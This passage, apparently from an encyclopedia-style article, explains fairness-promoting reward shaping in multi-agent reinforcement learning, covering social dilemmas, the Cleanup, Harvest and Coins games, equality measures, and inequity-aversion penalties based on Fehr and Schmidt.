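# Fairness-promoting reward shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning

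## Markov games, social dilemmas and measures of equal outcomes

Fairness-promoting reward shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The designer has to decide whose reward each agent should pursue. Agents that pursue only their own may deplete a shared resource and all end up with little reward, whereas agents that pursue the group's total may collect a lot together but leave nearly all of it to one or two of them. Fairness-promoting methods change the reward itself. Some add a term that depends on how reward is distributed in the group, such as a penalty for receiving less or more than others (inequity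 aversion). Others train the agents on a formula that combines everyone's rewards into one number (a welfare function).

### Markov games and independent learners

The usual setting is a Markov game, a multi-step game in which several agents act at once. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, describe it as follows. At each step, the game is in some state $s$. Each of the $N$ agents sees only part of that state (in their experiments, a window of 15 by 15 grid cells) and picks an action. The joint action $\vec a$ and chance determine the next state, and each agent $i$ receives its own reward $r_i(s, \vec a)$. This reward from the environment is called the extrinsic reward, to distinguish it from any reward a designer adds.

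A policy $\pi_i$ is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each observation, it gives the probability of each action. The agent trains to maximise its expected discounted return,

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots\right],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. The expectation runs over everybody's actions, so an agent's value depends on the policies of all the others as well as its own.

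Most experiments in this field use independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a kind of bounded rationality, because no agent reasons about how the others are learning. To each agent, the environment appears to keep changing, so selfish independent learners may fail to settle on stable policies. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) notes that this problem disappears if both players train on the sum of their rewards, because the pair then amounts to a single agent optimising one reward. However, the sum does not account for how rewards are divided between the players.

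### Social dilemmas

The smallest case of conflict between individual and group interests is a Prisoner's Dilemma with two players and one move each. It is the example game throughout, with the payoffs below (the row player's first).

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two selfish players therefore both defect and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing its own move alone.

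Leibo and colleagues label the payoffs R for mutual cooperation (here 4), P for mutual defection (2), T for the temptation to exploit a cooperator (5) and S for the sucker who cooperates with a defector (1). A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. The example meets all these conditions. The condition on 2R rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. In the example, taking turns gives each player an average of 3 a round, while steady cooperation gives 4.

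Agents may defect out of greed, when T > R, or out of fear, when P > S. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S, and both equal 1 in the example game. Other dilemmas have only one of these motives. In Stag Hunt, an agent's only reason to defect is fear that its partner will, so the dilemma disappears if the agent can count on its partner to cooperate. In Chicken, the motive is greed, so an agent that can count on its partner to cooperate gains by defecting.

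In a Markov game, only a pattern of actions over many steps can count as cooperation or defection, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of policies. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples and can shoot a beam that removes the other for a while. Leibo and colleagues used policies trained where apples were plentiful and conflict had little effect as the cooperators, and policies trained under scarcity as the defectors. They played the two kinds against each other and entered the average results in a two-by-two table. If the entries satisfy the inequalities above, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) still uses these conditions. The table leaves out some information about the game, because Gathering and a hunting game called Wolfpack both reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the same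 factor encouraged cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other.

With more than two players, the payoff table becomes unwieldy, so Hughes and colleagues replace it with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The diagram plots one player's payoff against $\ell$, the number of other players who cooperate. One curve shows what the player earns by cooperating, $R_c(\ell+1)$, and the other shows what it earns by defecting, $R_d(\ell)$. In a social dilemma, a player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it is exploited by defectors. The defectors' curve must also be higher somewhere. If it is higher at the left, where few others cooperate, the motive to defect is called fear, and if it is higher at the right, where many do, the motive is called greed. In the example game, the cooperators' curve runs from 1 to 4 and the defectors'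 from 2 to 5, so defecting always earns a player one unit more. But if every player defects, each earns 2 instead of the 4 they would earn if all cooperated.

### Cleanup, Harvest and Coins

Most of the evidence on fairness terms comes from three games. In Cleanup, as Hughes and colleagues built it, five agents share a field of apples and a river. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1, and no other action is rewarded. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a threshold they stop growing. Each episode begins just past that threshold, so no agent can eat until one has left the field to clean the river. The new apples then grow in the field, away from the agent that cleaned. Economists call this a public goods dilemma, in which one player gives up reward to provide something everyone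 can use.

In Harvest, apples regrow at a rate that depends on how many other apples remain within two cells. The chance per step is 0.05 with three or more neighbours, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An empty spot therefore refills in about 20 steps on average if it has at least three neighbours, and in about 200 if it has one. If agents pick a patch clean, it stays empty for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. This is a commons dilemma because an agent cooperates by leaving apples unpicked, and another agent may then take them.

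Both games give every agent a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. No agent receives the fine, so each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51, the value of 51 apples. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained selfish agents in close variants of the two games. Returns were negative at first because the agents fined one another so often. The agents soon learned to stop fining but did not learn to cooperate.

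Coins is a two-player game in which each coin has one player's colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a board of 5 by 5 cells. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking the other player's coin therefore gives the taker +1 and the pair a total of −1. Training agents on their own reward produced selfish agents that took coins of both colours, while training on the summed reward produced cooperative agents that took only their own colour. When paired with agents of the same type, cooperative agents averaged 68 points and selfish agents averaged 2.

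*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a more recent test suite, re-implemented these games to run fast on graphics processors and compared agents trained on their own reward with agents that all received one common reward. Mean returns in Clean Up were 0 with individual rewards and about 970 with the common reward. The corresponding figures were 67 and 420 in the open version of Harvest, and 39 and 164 in Coins. The paper's Schelling diagrams show greed in Clean Up, where at least three agents have to clean before apples grow and any further agent gains by staying in the field. They show fear in Harvest. In the open version, a single defector severely reduces everyone's returns by eating the last apple of a patch.

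Guo and colleagues also find fear in Coins, but no greed when the partner cooperates. This is surprising because the original rules give an agent a reward of 1 for taking its partner's coin whatever the partner does, and Lerer and Peysakhovich saw a selfish learner discover how to exploit a partner who always cooperated. A likely explanation is that a Schelling diagram describes the particular trained policies used to make it. Guo and colleagues took their cooperators from common-reward training and their defectors from selfish training, and a defector trained only with other defectors may not be the best at exploiting a cooperator. Hughes and colleagues instead forced the behaviour, for example by removing some agents' ability to clean. Whether a sequential game shows fear or greed therefore depends partly on how the experiment produces its cooperators and defectors.

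### Four measures of a group's outcome

One number cannot describe how such a group is doing. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) showed why in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They used the forerunner of Harvest, in which a beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. At first the agents wandered at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they picked well enough to wipe out the stock, and at the low point they collected less than half of what random behaviour had brought in. The total recovered from about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its old level, because the agents had learned to shoot one another. This left fewer pickers on the map at any moment, so the apples could grow back. A researcher who followed only the total would have concluded that the group had simply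 recovered. Inequality also rose on maps with regions that an agent could defend.

The total in question is the collective return, the sum of all agents' returns over an episode. For its distribution Perolat and colleagues use an equality score, one minus the Gini coefficient that economists apply to incomes:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}{N\,(R_1 + \dots + R_N)}.$$

Here $R_i$ is agent $i$'s undiscounted return, and the numerator sums over every pair of agents once. The fraction is the average difference in return between two agents drawn at random, divided by twice the mean return. A score of 1 means that all agents earn the same return.

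A second strand of work prefers the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean $\bar R$. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) writes it as

$$\mathrm{CV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(R_i - \bar R)^2}{\bar R^2}}.$$

The minimum return is the return of the worst-off agent. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports it along with the maximum return and the coefficient of variation. A lower coefficient of variation means more equal returns, and 0 means perfect equality.

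Take two groups of five. In one, every agent returns 10. In the other the returns are 40, 5, 5, 0 and 0. Both collect 50. For the second group the gaps between the ten possible pairs add up to 170. The formula divides this by 5 × 50 = 250. The Gini coefficient is 0.68 and the equality score 0.32. The squared distances from the mean of 10 are 900, 25, 25, 100 and 100, or 1,150 in all; a quarter of that is 287.5, its square root is about 17, and division by the mean gives about 1.70. (Some authors divide by $N$ where this formula has $N-1$, and would get 1.52 from the same returns.)

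| Returns | Collective return | Equality score | Coefficient of variation | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 40, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 50 | 0.32 | 1.70 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The group in the bottom row has a tenth of the first group's income and the same perfect equality score. Both equality measures are relative, so multiplying or dividing everyone's return by ten changes neither. They don't measure how well off the agents are, and a method can improve both by making the rich agents poorer without making anyone richer. An equality score is useful only alongside the collective return or the minimum return.

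With five agents and no negative returns, the equality score cannot fall below 0.2, its value when one agent takes everything, so 0.32 is closer to the floor than it looks. If nobody earns anything, as happens to selfish agents in Cleanup, the formula divides zero by zero. Fines cause a worse problem because they can make the total return negative. Suppose five agents hold 10 each and one of them fines another. The returns become 10, 10, 10, 9 and −40, which total −1, and the formula gives an equality score of 41.4. Selfish populations in McKee and colleagues' version of Cleanup did end training with a negative average collective return, −9.9. Equality figures from early training, or from any group that fines heavily, are therefore suspect.

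### Reward shaping that keeps the game and reward shaping that changes it

Reward shaping means training an agent on something other than the extrinsic reward. Engineers first used it to speed up learning, by paying out small bonuses on the way to a distant goal, and the worry was that an agent would learn to farm the bonuses. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this for a single agent. Assign to every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pay for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

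$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When these bonuses are summed over a long run with discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Every policy's value shifts by the same constant, so the best policy remains the best. Conversely, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any addition of a different form may lead the agent to a worse policy, unless one knows more about the environment.

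With several agents, reward shaping should preserve the set of Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proofs to this case in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). The same cancellation applies to each agent. If an agent's value shifts by the same constant under every combination of policies, a change of policy that did not benefit it before still does not. Devlin and Kudenko note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) that shaping can still improve the joint policy agents learn, presumably because many games have several equilibria and the bonuses affect which one learning reaches. But it cannot create a cooperative equilibrium where there was none. In the example game, potential-based shaping could at most add the same constant to all four of a player's payoffs, so defecting would still earn 1 more in every case.

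Fairness terms are meant to change a game's equilibria, which potential-based shaping rules out. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation in the example game is worth 8 to each, mutual defection 4, and the mixed outcomes 6. Cooperating then earns a player 8 rather than 6 if the partner cooperates, and 6 rather than 4 if the partner defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium, in what the paper calls "a different game with a different answer". McKee and colleagues borrow two terms for this from social psychology. The "given matrix" holds the payoffs that the rules set, and the "effective matrix" holds the payoffs as a player with certain preferences values them. Agents train on the effective matrix, but all four outcome measures should use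 the given matrix, because an altruistic agent can have a high shaped reward with an extrinsic return of zero.

The designer of a fairness term thus gives up the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved, and needs some other reason to expect a good result. The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that a programmer who builds fairness into the reward cannot precisely control how fair the outcomes are. Part of the difficulty is that the term is added to each agent's reward separately, while equality is a property of the group. If every agent is rewarded for the group's total, for example, the agents have no reason to prefer the first row of the table above to the second, since both rows add up to 50. McKee and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiments. Their uniformly altruistic populations earned high collective returns, but the researchers were surprised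 to find the rewards concentrated among a small share of the agents. The definitions do not guarantee that agents each trained on their own fairness-shaped reward will produce fair outcomes as a group. Whether they do depends on the fairness term and the game.

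## Penalties for earning less or more than others (inequity aversion)

Inequity aversion, the penalty for earning less or more than others, comes from economics. In bargaining experiments, many people turn down money rather than accept a small share, yet in experimental markets people accept very lopsided deals. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, explained both results by assuming that some people dislike earning less than others and, less strongly, dislike earning more. The rules of the game determine whether these people can reduce the inequality.

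### The envy term and the guilt term

Suppose that $N$ players receive payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_N$. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, player $i$ values the outcome at

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

The sum with weight $\alpha_i$ is the envy term, which adds up how far each better-off player is ahead of player $i$. The sum with weight $\beta_i$ is the guilt term, which adds up how far player $i$ is ahead of each worse-off player. Dividing by $N-1$ stops the penalties from growing merely because the group is larger.

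The unequal group from the previous section has returns of 40, 5, 5, 0 and 0. If every agent has α = 1 and β = 0.5, the richest agent is ahead of the others by 35, 35, 40 and 40, or 150 in total. Its guilt penalty is 0.5 × 150/4 = 18.75, so its adjusted return is 21.25. An agent with 5 is 35 behind the richest agent and 5 ahead of each agent with 0. Its penalties are 8.75 for envy and 1.25 for guilt, so its adjusted return is −5. An agent with 0 has an adjusted return of −12.5. Agents in the equal group have no penalties, so each keeps its full return of 10.

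The comparisons are self-centred, so each player's penalty ignores inequality among the others. The richest agent in the example would get the same guilt penalty if one of the other four held all of the remaining 10, because the sum of its leads would still be 150. The formula also treats an equal split as fair. Fehr and Schmidt defend this for laboratory experiments, where subjects arrive as equals and get their roles at random, but it is harder to defend for agents with different abilities or tasks.

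Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead of one other player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to them, because giving it away costs one dollar and narrows the gap by two. At β = 1, the player would be willing to burn a dollar to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind will pay a dollar to make the other lose $1.25.

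### Evidence from laboratory games

Much of the support for the model comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share $s$ of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would take any positive offer. An inequity-averse responder values an offer below half at $s - \alpha(1-2s)$, because the proposer is ahead by $1-2s$, and does better to refuse if

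$$s < \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

With α = 1, the lowest acceptable share is a third, and with α = 4 it is 44 per cent. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt pooled, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent.

Inequity-averse players can still produce very unequal outcomes in a market. In one experiment, nine proposers made competing offers to a single responder, who could accept only the highest. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything. A proposer who dislikes inequality cannot prevent it, because another proposer will win with a higher offer, so even strongly inequity-averse proposers raise their offers.

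Public goods experiments are closer to the social dilemmas studied in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each player decides how much of an endowment to contribute, and every unit contributed returns a fraction $a$ of a unit to each player. Each unit therefore costs its contributor $1-a$, and a player whose β is below $1-a$ never contributes. In the last round of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt surveyed, 73 per cent of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing. But when subjects in another experiment could pay to reduce one another's earnings, roughly 80 per cent contributed everything.

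Envy accounts for the difference. A contributor who has fallen behind a free-rider can narrow the gap by punishing, and if α is high enough, this is worth the cost. The threat then makes free-riding unprofitable for selfish players. Fehr and Schmidt show that in a group of four with $a = 0.4$, where punishing costs a fifth of the damage done, a single enforcer can sustain full contributions from everyone. Its envy weight α must be at least 1.5 to make the threat credible, and its guilt weight β must be at least 0.6 to keep it from free-riding itself.

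To check whether one population could produce all these results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a distribution of weights that fits ultimatum offers and refusals, ranging from no aversion in 30 per cent of people to α = 4 in 10 per cent. They calculated that about 61 per cent of randomly formed groups of four would then contain enough enforcers. They call the test crude, and the model clearly fails in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Under the linear formula, a dictator gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. In one experiment they cite, about 60 per cent of dictators gave something in between. A guilt penalty that rises more than proportionally with the gap would fix this.

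### Do people really dislike inequality?

Charness and Rabin (2002) argue in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* that the games supporting the model share a weakness. In those games, a player who destroys money nearly always both reduces inequality and retaliates against someone who behaved badly. To separate these motives, they ran 29 small games with 467 participants. In one game, a player could keep the payoffs at 400 each or give up 25 of their own to raise the other player's payoff from 400 to 750. An inequity-averse player would not choose the second option, which costs them money and leaves them behind, but about half of the players chose it.

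In Charness and Rabin's experiments, 31 per cent of players kept the other person's payoff at 400 when they could have raised it to 750 at no cost to themselves. None of 36 players rejected a division of 800 for the other person and 200 for themselves. Across the games in which one player alone decided, inequity aversion was consistent with 75 per cent of choices. The rival account, in which people want to raise everyone's payoff and particularly the lowest, was consistent with 97 per cent. Charness and Rabin do not claim to have refuted inequity aversion. Their subjects varied, and some did try to reduce differences in payoff.

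Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, offered subjects choices in which reducing inequality made people poorer. In one treatment, the subject received 8 German marks regardless of their choice, and picked one of these pairs of payoffs for a richer and a poorer person.

| Option | Richer person | Person choosing | Poorer person | Share of subjects |
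|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 5 | 70% |
| B | 13 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| C | 10 | 8 | 1 | 3% |

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives option A a value of 3.25 and option C a value of 5.25. Option C scores higher, even though it takes 4 from the poorest person, because it also takes 6 from the richest, who is far ahead of the person choosing in option A. Only one subject in 30 chose option C. In a statistical model of all the choices, neither the envy term nor the guilt term was significant once Engelmann and Strobel controlled for the total payoff and the lowest payoff. When they left out the lowest payoff, inequality seemed to matter a great deal. Earlier evidence for inequity aversion may therefore partly reflect concern for the poorest person.

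Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that the subjects were economics and business students, who learn early that efficiency is desirable. Fehr and colleagues softened the claim in a later version of the paper, attributing the results only partly to the choice of subjects, and Engelmann and Strobel published a reply in 2006. The objection has less force against Charness and Rabin, who ran the 25-for-350 choice both in Barcelona, mostly with economics and business students, and in Berkeley, with students from a wider range of fields. In Barcelona 48 per cent made the sacrifice, compared with 50 per cent in Berkeley.

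Designers of artificial agents need the term to improve the agents' behavior, not to describe people accurately. However, an agent trained on this formula has the preferences in the table, including the preference for option C. The formula also does not account for intentions, so an envious agent has the same reason to act against a lucky agent as against a greedy one.

### Guilt and envy in the example game

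When both players in the example game become inequity-averse, only the payoffs in the unequal outcomes change. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1. Because of this difference of 4, the defector's payoff falls to $5 - 4\beta$ and the cooperator's falls to $1 - 4\alpha$.

If the partner cooperates, cooperating pays at least as well as defecting when $4 \geq 5 - 4\beta$, that is, when

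$$\beta \geq \frac{5-4}{5-1} = 0.25.$$

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting, and the denominator is the lead that defecting creates. Mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium when β is at or above this threshold. The threshold agrees with the public goods condition above. Cooperating in the example game has the same effect as putting 4 into a pot that returns 3 to each player, so $a$ is 0.75 and β must be at least $1 - a = 0.25$.

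If the partner defects, however, defecting still pays 2, and cooperating pays $1 - 4\alpha$. Guilt plays no part in this comparison, since neither choice puts the player ahead. Envy raises the advantage of defecting from 1 to $1 + 4\alpha$. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −3 | 2, 2 |

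The Prisoner's Dilemma has turned into a Stag Hunt. The motive of greed is gone, because exploiting a cooperator now pays less than cooperating with it. The motive of fear has grown from 1 to 5. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria, and a player does better to cooperate only if it expects its partner to cooperate with a probability above

$$p = \frac{1+4\alpha}{4\alpha+4\beta}.$$

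With β = 0.5, this probability is 1/2 without envy (α = 0) and 5/6 with α = 1. In the second case, two independent learners that start by choosing at random would find defection more rewarding and would probably settle on it, even though β is twice the threshold for making cooperation an equilibrium.

Envy has this effect because the example game offers no way to act on it except to defect. In games with punishment, envy can help cooperation, as the public goods experiments indicate. It also does less harm if the players move in turn. A second mover who feels guilt answers cooperation with cooperation, so even a selfish first mover has a reason to cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated far more often than players who chose at the same time.

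### From single payoffs to a stream of rewards

In the 2000s, Katja Verbeeck, Ann Nowé, Steven de Jong and Karl Tuyls built learning agents based on inequity aversion, known as *homo egualis* agents. Hughes, Tuyls and colleagues wrote in 2018 that computational work on inequity aversion had dealt only with matrix games, which have payoffs but no changing state. They extended inequity aversion to Markov games, where the main difficulty is that agents receive their rewards at different times.

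If agents compare their rewards step by step, a fair arrangement can incur more inequity than an unfair one. Suppose two agents take turns eating apples, one apple per step, and each apple gives a reward of 1. They earn the same over time, but their rewards differ by 1 at every step. If instead one agent eats an apple every second step and the other never eats, their rewards differ by 1 at only half of the steps, so the total inequity is half as large.

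Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards. Each agent $j$ has a running total that fades over time,

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $r_j^t$ is its extrinsic reward at step $t$, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast past rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, for instance, the agents that take turns end up with smoothed rewards of about 5.3 and 4.7, which swap at each step, so the gap is only about 0.5. When one agent does all the eating, the gap averages 5. The unfair arrangement now incurs about ten times as much inequity as the fair one.

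The shaped reward is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with smoothed rewards in the comparisons:

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t, 0).$$

(The paper misprints the guilt term by subtracting $e_j$ from itself.) The agent's own reward enters the formula unsmoothed. The paper also assumes that each agent can observe everyone's smoothed reward at every step, which is a strong assumption because in many real settings agents do not know what others earn.

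Before studying social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues built three simpler games to test whether agents trained on this reward behave like inequity-averse people. In each game, two agents are in separate rooms and can affect each other only through a button.

- In Dictate apples, all the apples start in the left room. The left agent can press a button that moves every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room.
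- In Give apples, the left agent starts with twice as many apples as the right one. Its button adds apples to the right room at no cost to its own supply.
- In Take apples, the left agent again has twice as many, but the right agent has the button. Pressing it removes whatever apples are still in the left room.

Selfish agents have no reason to press any of these buttons, and they behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in Give apples and in Dictate apples, where pressing could only lower their own extrinsic reward. Envious agents pressed the button in Take apples, destroying the other agent's apples without gaining any. This pattern matches what the formula implies and confirms that the learning algorithm can pick up both motives from rewards. The results provide little evidence about whether the motives help a group, though the behaviour in Take apples shows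 that envy can be purely destructive.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

For the main experiments, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent learned independently with the same actor-critic algorithm, which trains one network output to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward will follow. After trying many weights, they got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The baseline agents, trained on extrinsic reward alone, did not reach good collective outcomes in either game.

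In groups of five guilty agents playing Cleanup, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste from the river, and the collective return was high. The guilt term works well in this game because an agent that eats while others go without can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning. While it cleans, it stops adding to its own smoothed reward, and the others raise theirs by eating the apples that its cleaning makes possible. Agents can discover this by trial and error.

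Envy did not improve cooperation in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine an agent that is ahead of it, but the fine does not make cleaning more attractive. It may push the fined agent to try something else, but it does not direct that agent towards cleaning the river.

In Harvest, where cooperating means leaving apples unpicked, the results were reversed. When all five agents had the guilt term, the collective return rose only slightly above the baseline. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent's lead over the others depends on where apples happen to be, which changes quickly, so guilt is a noisy signal of whether the agent is harvesting sustainably. The envy term improved the collective return much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. The envious agent fined those that took too much, which learned to take less.

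A rough calculation with these weights shows why fining becomes attractive. Suppose that an envious agent and three others have smoothed rewards of 10, while a fifth agent has reached 20 by eating. With α = 5, the envious agent's penalty at this step is 5 × 10/4 = 12.5. If it fines the fifth agent, it loses 1 and its target loses 50. The target is no longer ahead, but the three others now lead the envious agent by 1 each, which gives a penalty of 3.75. The envious agent's shaped reward improves by 12.5 − 3.75 − 1 = 7.75, while the group's extrinsic reward falls by 51.

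Hughes and colleagues measured apple consumption separately from collective return, and the comparison shows that fines used up a large part of what the group had gained. In the enforcement that Fehr and Schmidt describe, the threat of punishment is enough, and nobody has to carry it out in equilibrium. But learning agents do not know in advance that overharvesting will be punished. They find out by being fined, and they keep committing new offences as they explore.

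Guilt avoids such losses, but Hughes and colleagues found that most of a group must have the guilt term for it to work in Cleanup, because selfish agents can exploit guilty ones. A designer who controls the whole group can arrange this. If the designer controls only one or two agents, envy is the better choice, based on the experiments, provided that the game allows punishment and the other agents need to learn to abstain.

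### Whether the terms work as an early warning

The experiments don't establish why the penalties help. The obvious explanation is that they change the payoffs, as in the example game. Hughes and colleagues also propose an explanation based on how agents learn. Cleanup and Harvest are what they call intertemporal social dilemmas, in which defecting brings an immediate reward and the damage comes later. To learn not to overharvest, an agent has to connect an empty patch with apples it picked hundreds of steps earlier. Reinforcement learning algorithms are bad at this task, known as temporal credit assignment, because so much else has happened in between.

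With inequity penalties, an agent gets a much earlier signal of a distant loss. An agent that takes more than its share soon gets ahead in smoothed reward, so the guilt term lowers its shaped reward around the time of the offence. The other agents fall behind at the same moment, and if they are envious, they have a motive to fine it immediately.

To test this, Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest. In Cleanup, the delay removed the benefit to collective return. In Harvest, agents did not learn to police effectively when the envy penalty no longer coincided with overconsumption, and the gain in apples was lost.

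The result shows that the timing of the penalty matters, but it is weaker evidence that better credit assignment is the main benefit. A delayed penalty applies to whatever the agent is doing when it arrives, so it can mislead the agent as well as fail to inform it. Most shaped rewards would probably work less well if they were delayed in the same way. A stronger test would have left the agents' incentives unchanged and given them equally prompt information about long-term damage another way. If that had produced the same cooperation, credit assignment would be the better explanation.

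### How many cooperators each term needs

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues give a simplified account of why guilt and envy work in different games. The appendix swaps the symbols used in the rest of the paper, with α as the weight on guilt and β as the weight on envy, so $w$ denotes the guilt weight below.

Consider a large group of $N$ agents, of which $x$ cooperate. In the short term each cooperator earns $c$ and each defector earns more, $d$. The average payoff is therefore

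$$\bar R = d - (d-c)\frac{x}{N}.$$

A defector is ahead of this average by $(d-c)\,x/N$. With the guilt term its payoff becomes

$$\tilde D = d - w\,(d-c)\frac{x}{N}.$$

Cooperators are never ahead, so they still earn $c$. Cooperating pays better than defecting if $c > \tilde D$, which means that $d - c$ must be smaller than $w(d-c)\,x/N$. The payoffs cancel, and the condition is

$$\frac{x}{N} > \frac{1}{w}.$$

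Guilt thus sustains cooperation only when the share of cooperators exceeds $1/w$, where $w$ is the guilt weight. At $w = 2$, more than half the group must already be cooperating, and at $w = 4$, more than a quarter. A defector surrounded by other defectors earns little more than they do, so it incurs almost no guilt penalty. Hughes and colleagues argue that this explains their results, because the behaviour agents learn first in Cleanup produces enough cooperators for guilt to work, whereas in Harvest agents first learn to defect.

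The condition also means that a weight of 1 or less is never enough, whereas 0.25 was enough in the example game. The difference comes from how cooperation affects others. In the example game, a player that defects gains 1 but opens a gap of 4, because its partner also loses 3. In the appendix, cooperation helps nobody in the short term, so the gap between a defector and a cooperator equals the defector's gain. This makes it hard for guilt to deter defection, but the assumption is appropriate for a dilemma in which the benefits of cooperation arrive late.

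For envy, the appendix assumes that cooperators direct their fines mainly at defectors. Both types lose payoff in proportion to how far cooperators are behind the average, but defectors lose more. If $v_D$ and $v_C$ are the two rates of loss, cooperating pays better as long as

$$\frac{x}{N} < 1 - \frac{1}{v_D - v_C}.$$

The inequality is now reversed. Envy favours cooperation when cooperators are scarce and loses its effect as they become common, because fewer defectors are left to resent. If $v_D$ exceeds $v_C$ by 2, the group settles with half its members cooperating. This fits the finding that a single envious agent can start the process in Harvest. However, the argument depends on fines falling mainly on defectors, and the envy term gives agents a reason to fine anyone who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the policing must emerge before the argument applies.

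These thresholds cannot guide the choice of weights for training. The guilty agents in Cleanup cooperated with a weight of 0.05, for which the condition would require 2,000 per cent of the group to cooperate. The appendix compares single payoffs, whereas the trained agents compared smoothed rewards, in which a lasting gap accumulates to $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ times its size at one step. If γλ is 0.96, a lasting gap counts 25 times, so a weight of 0.05 acts like 1.25, and 80 per cent of the group must cooperate. If γλ is 0.98, the same weight acts like 2.5, and 40 per cent is enough. The value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing γλ, which determines how quickly the smoothed rewards fade.

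## A target balance between own and others' reward (social value orientation)

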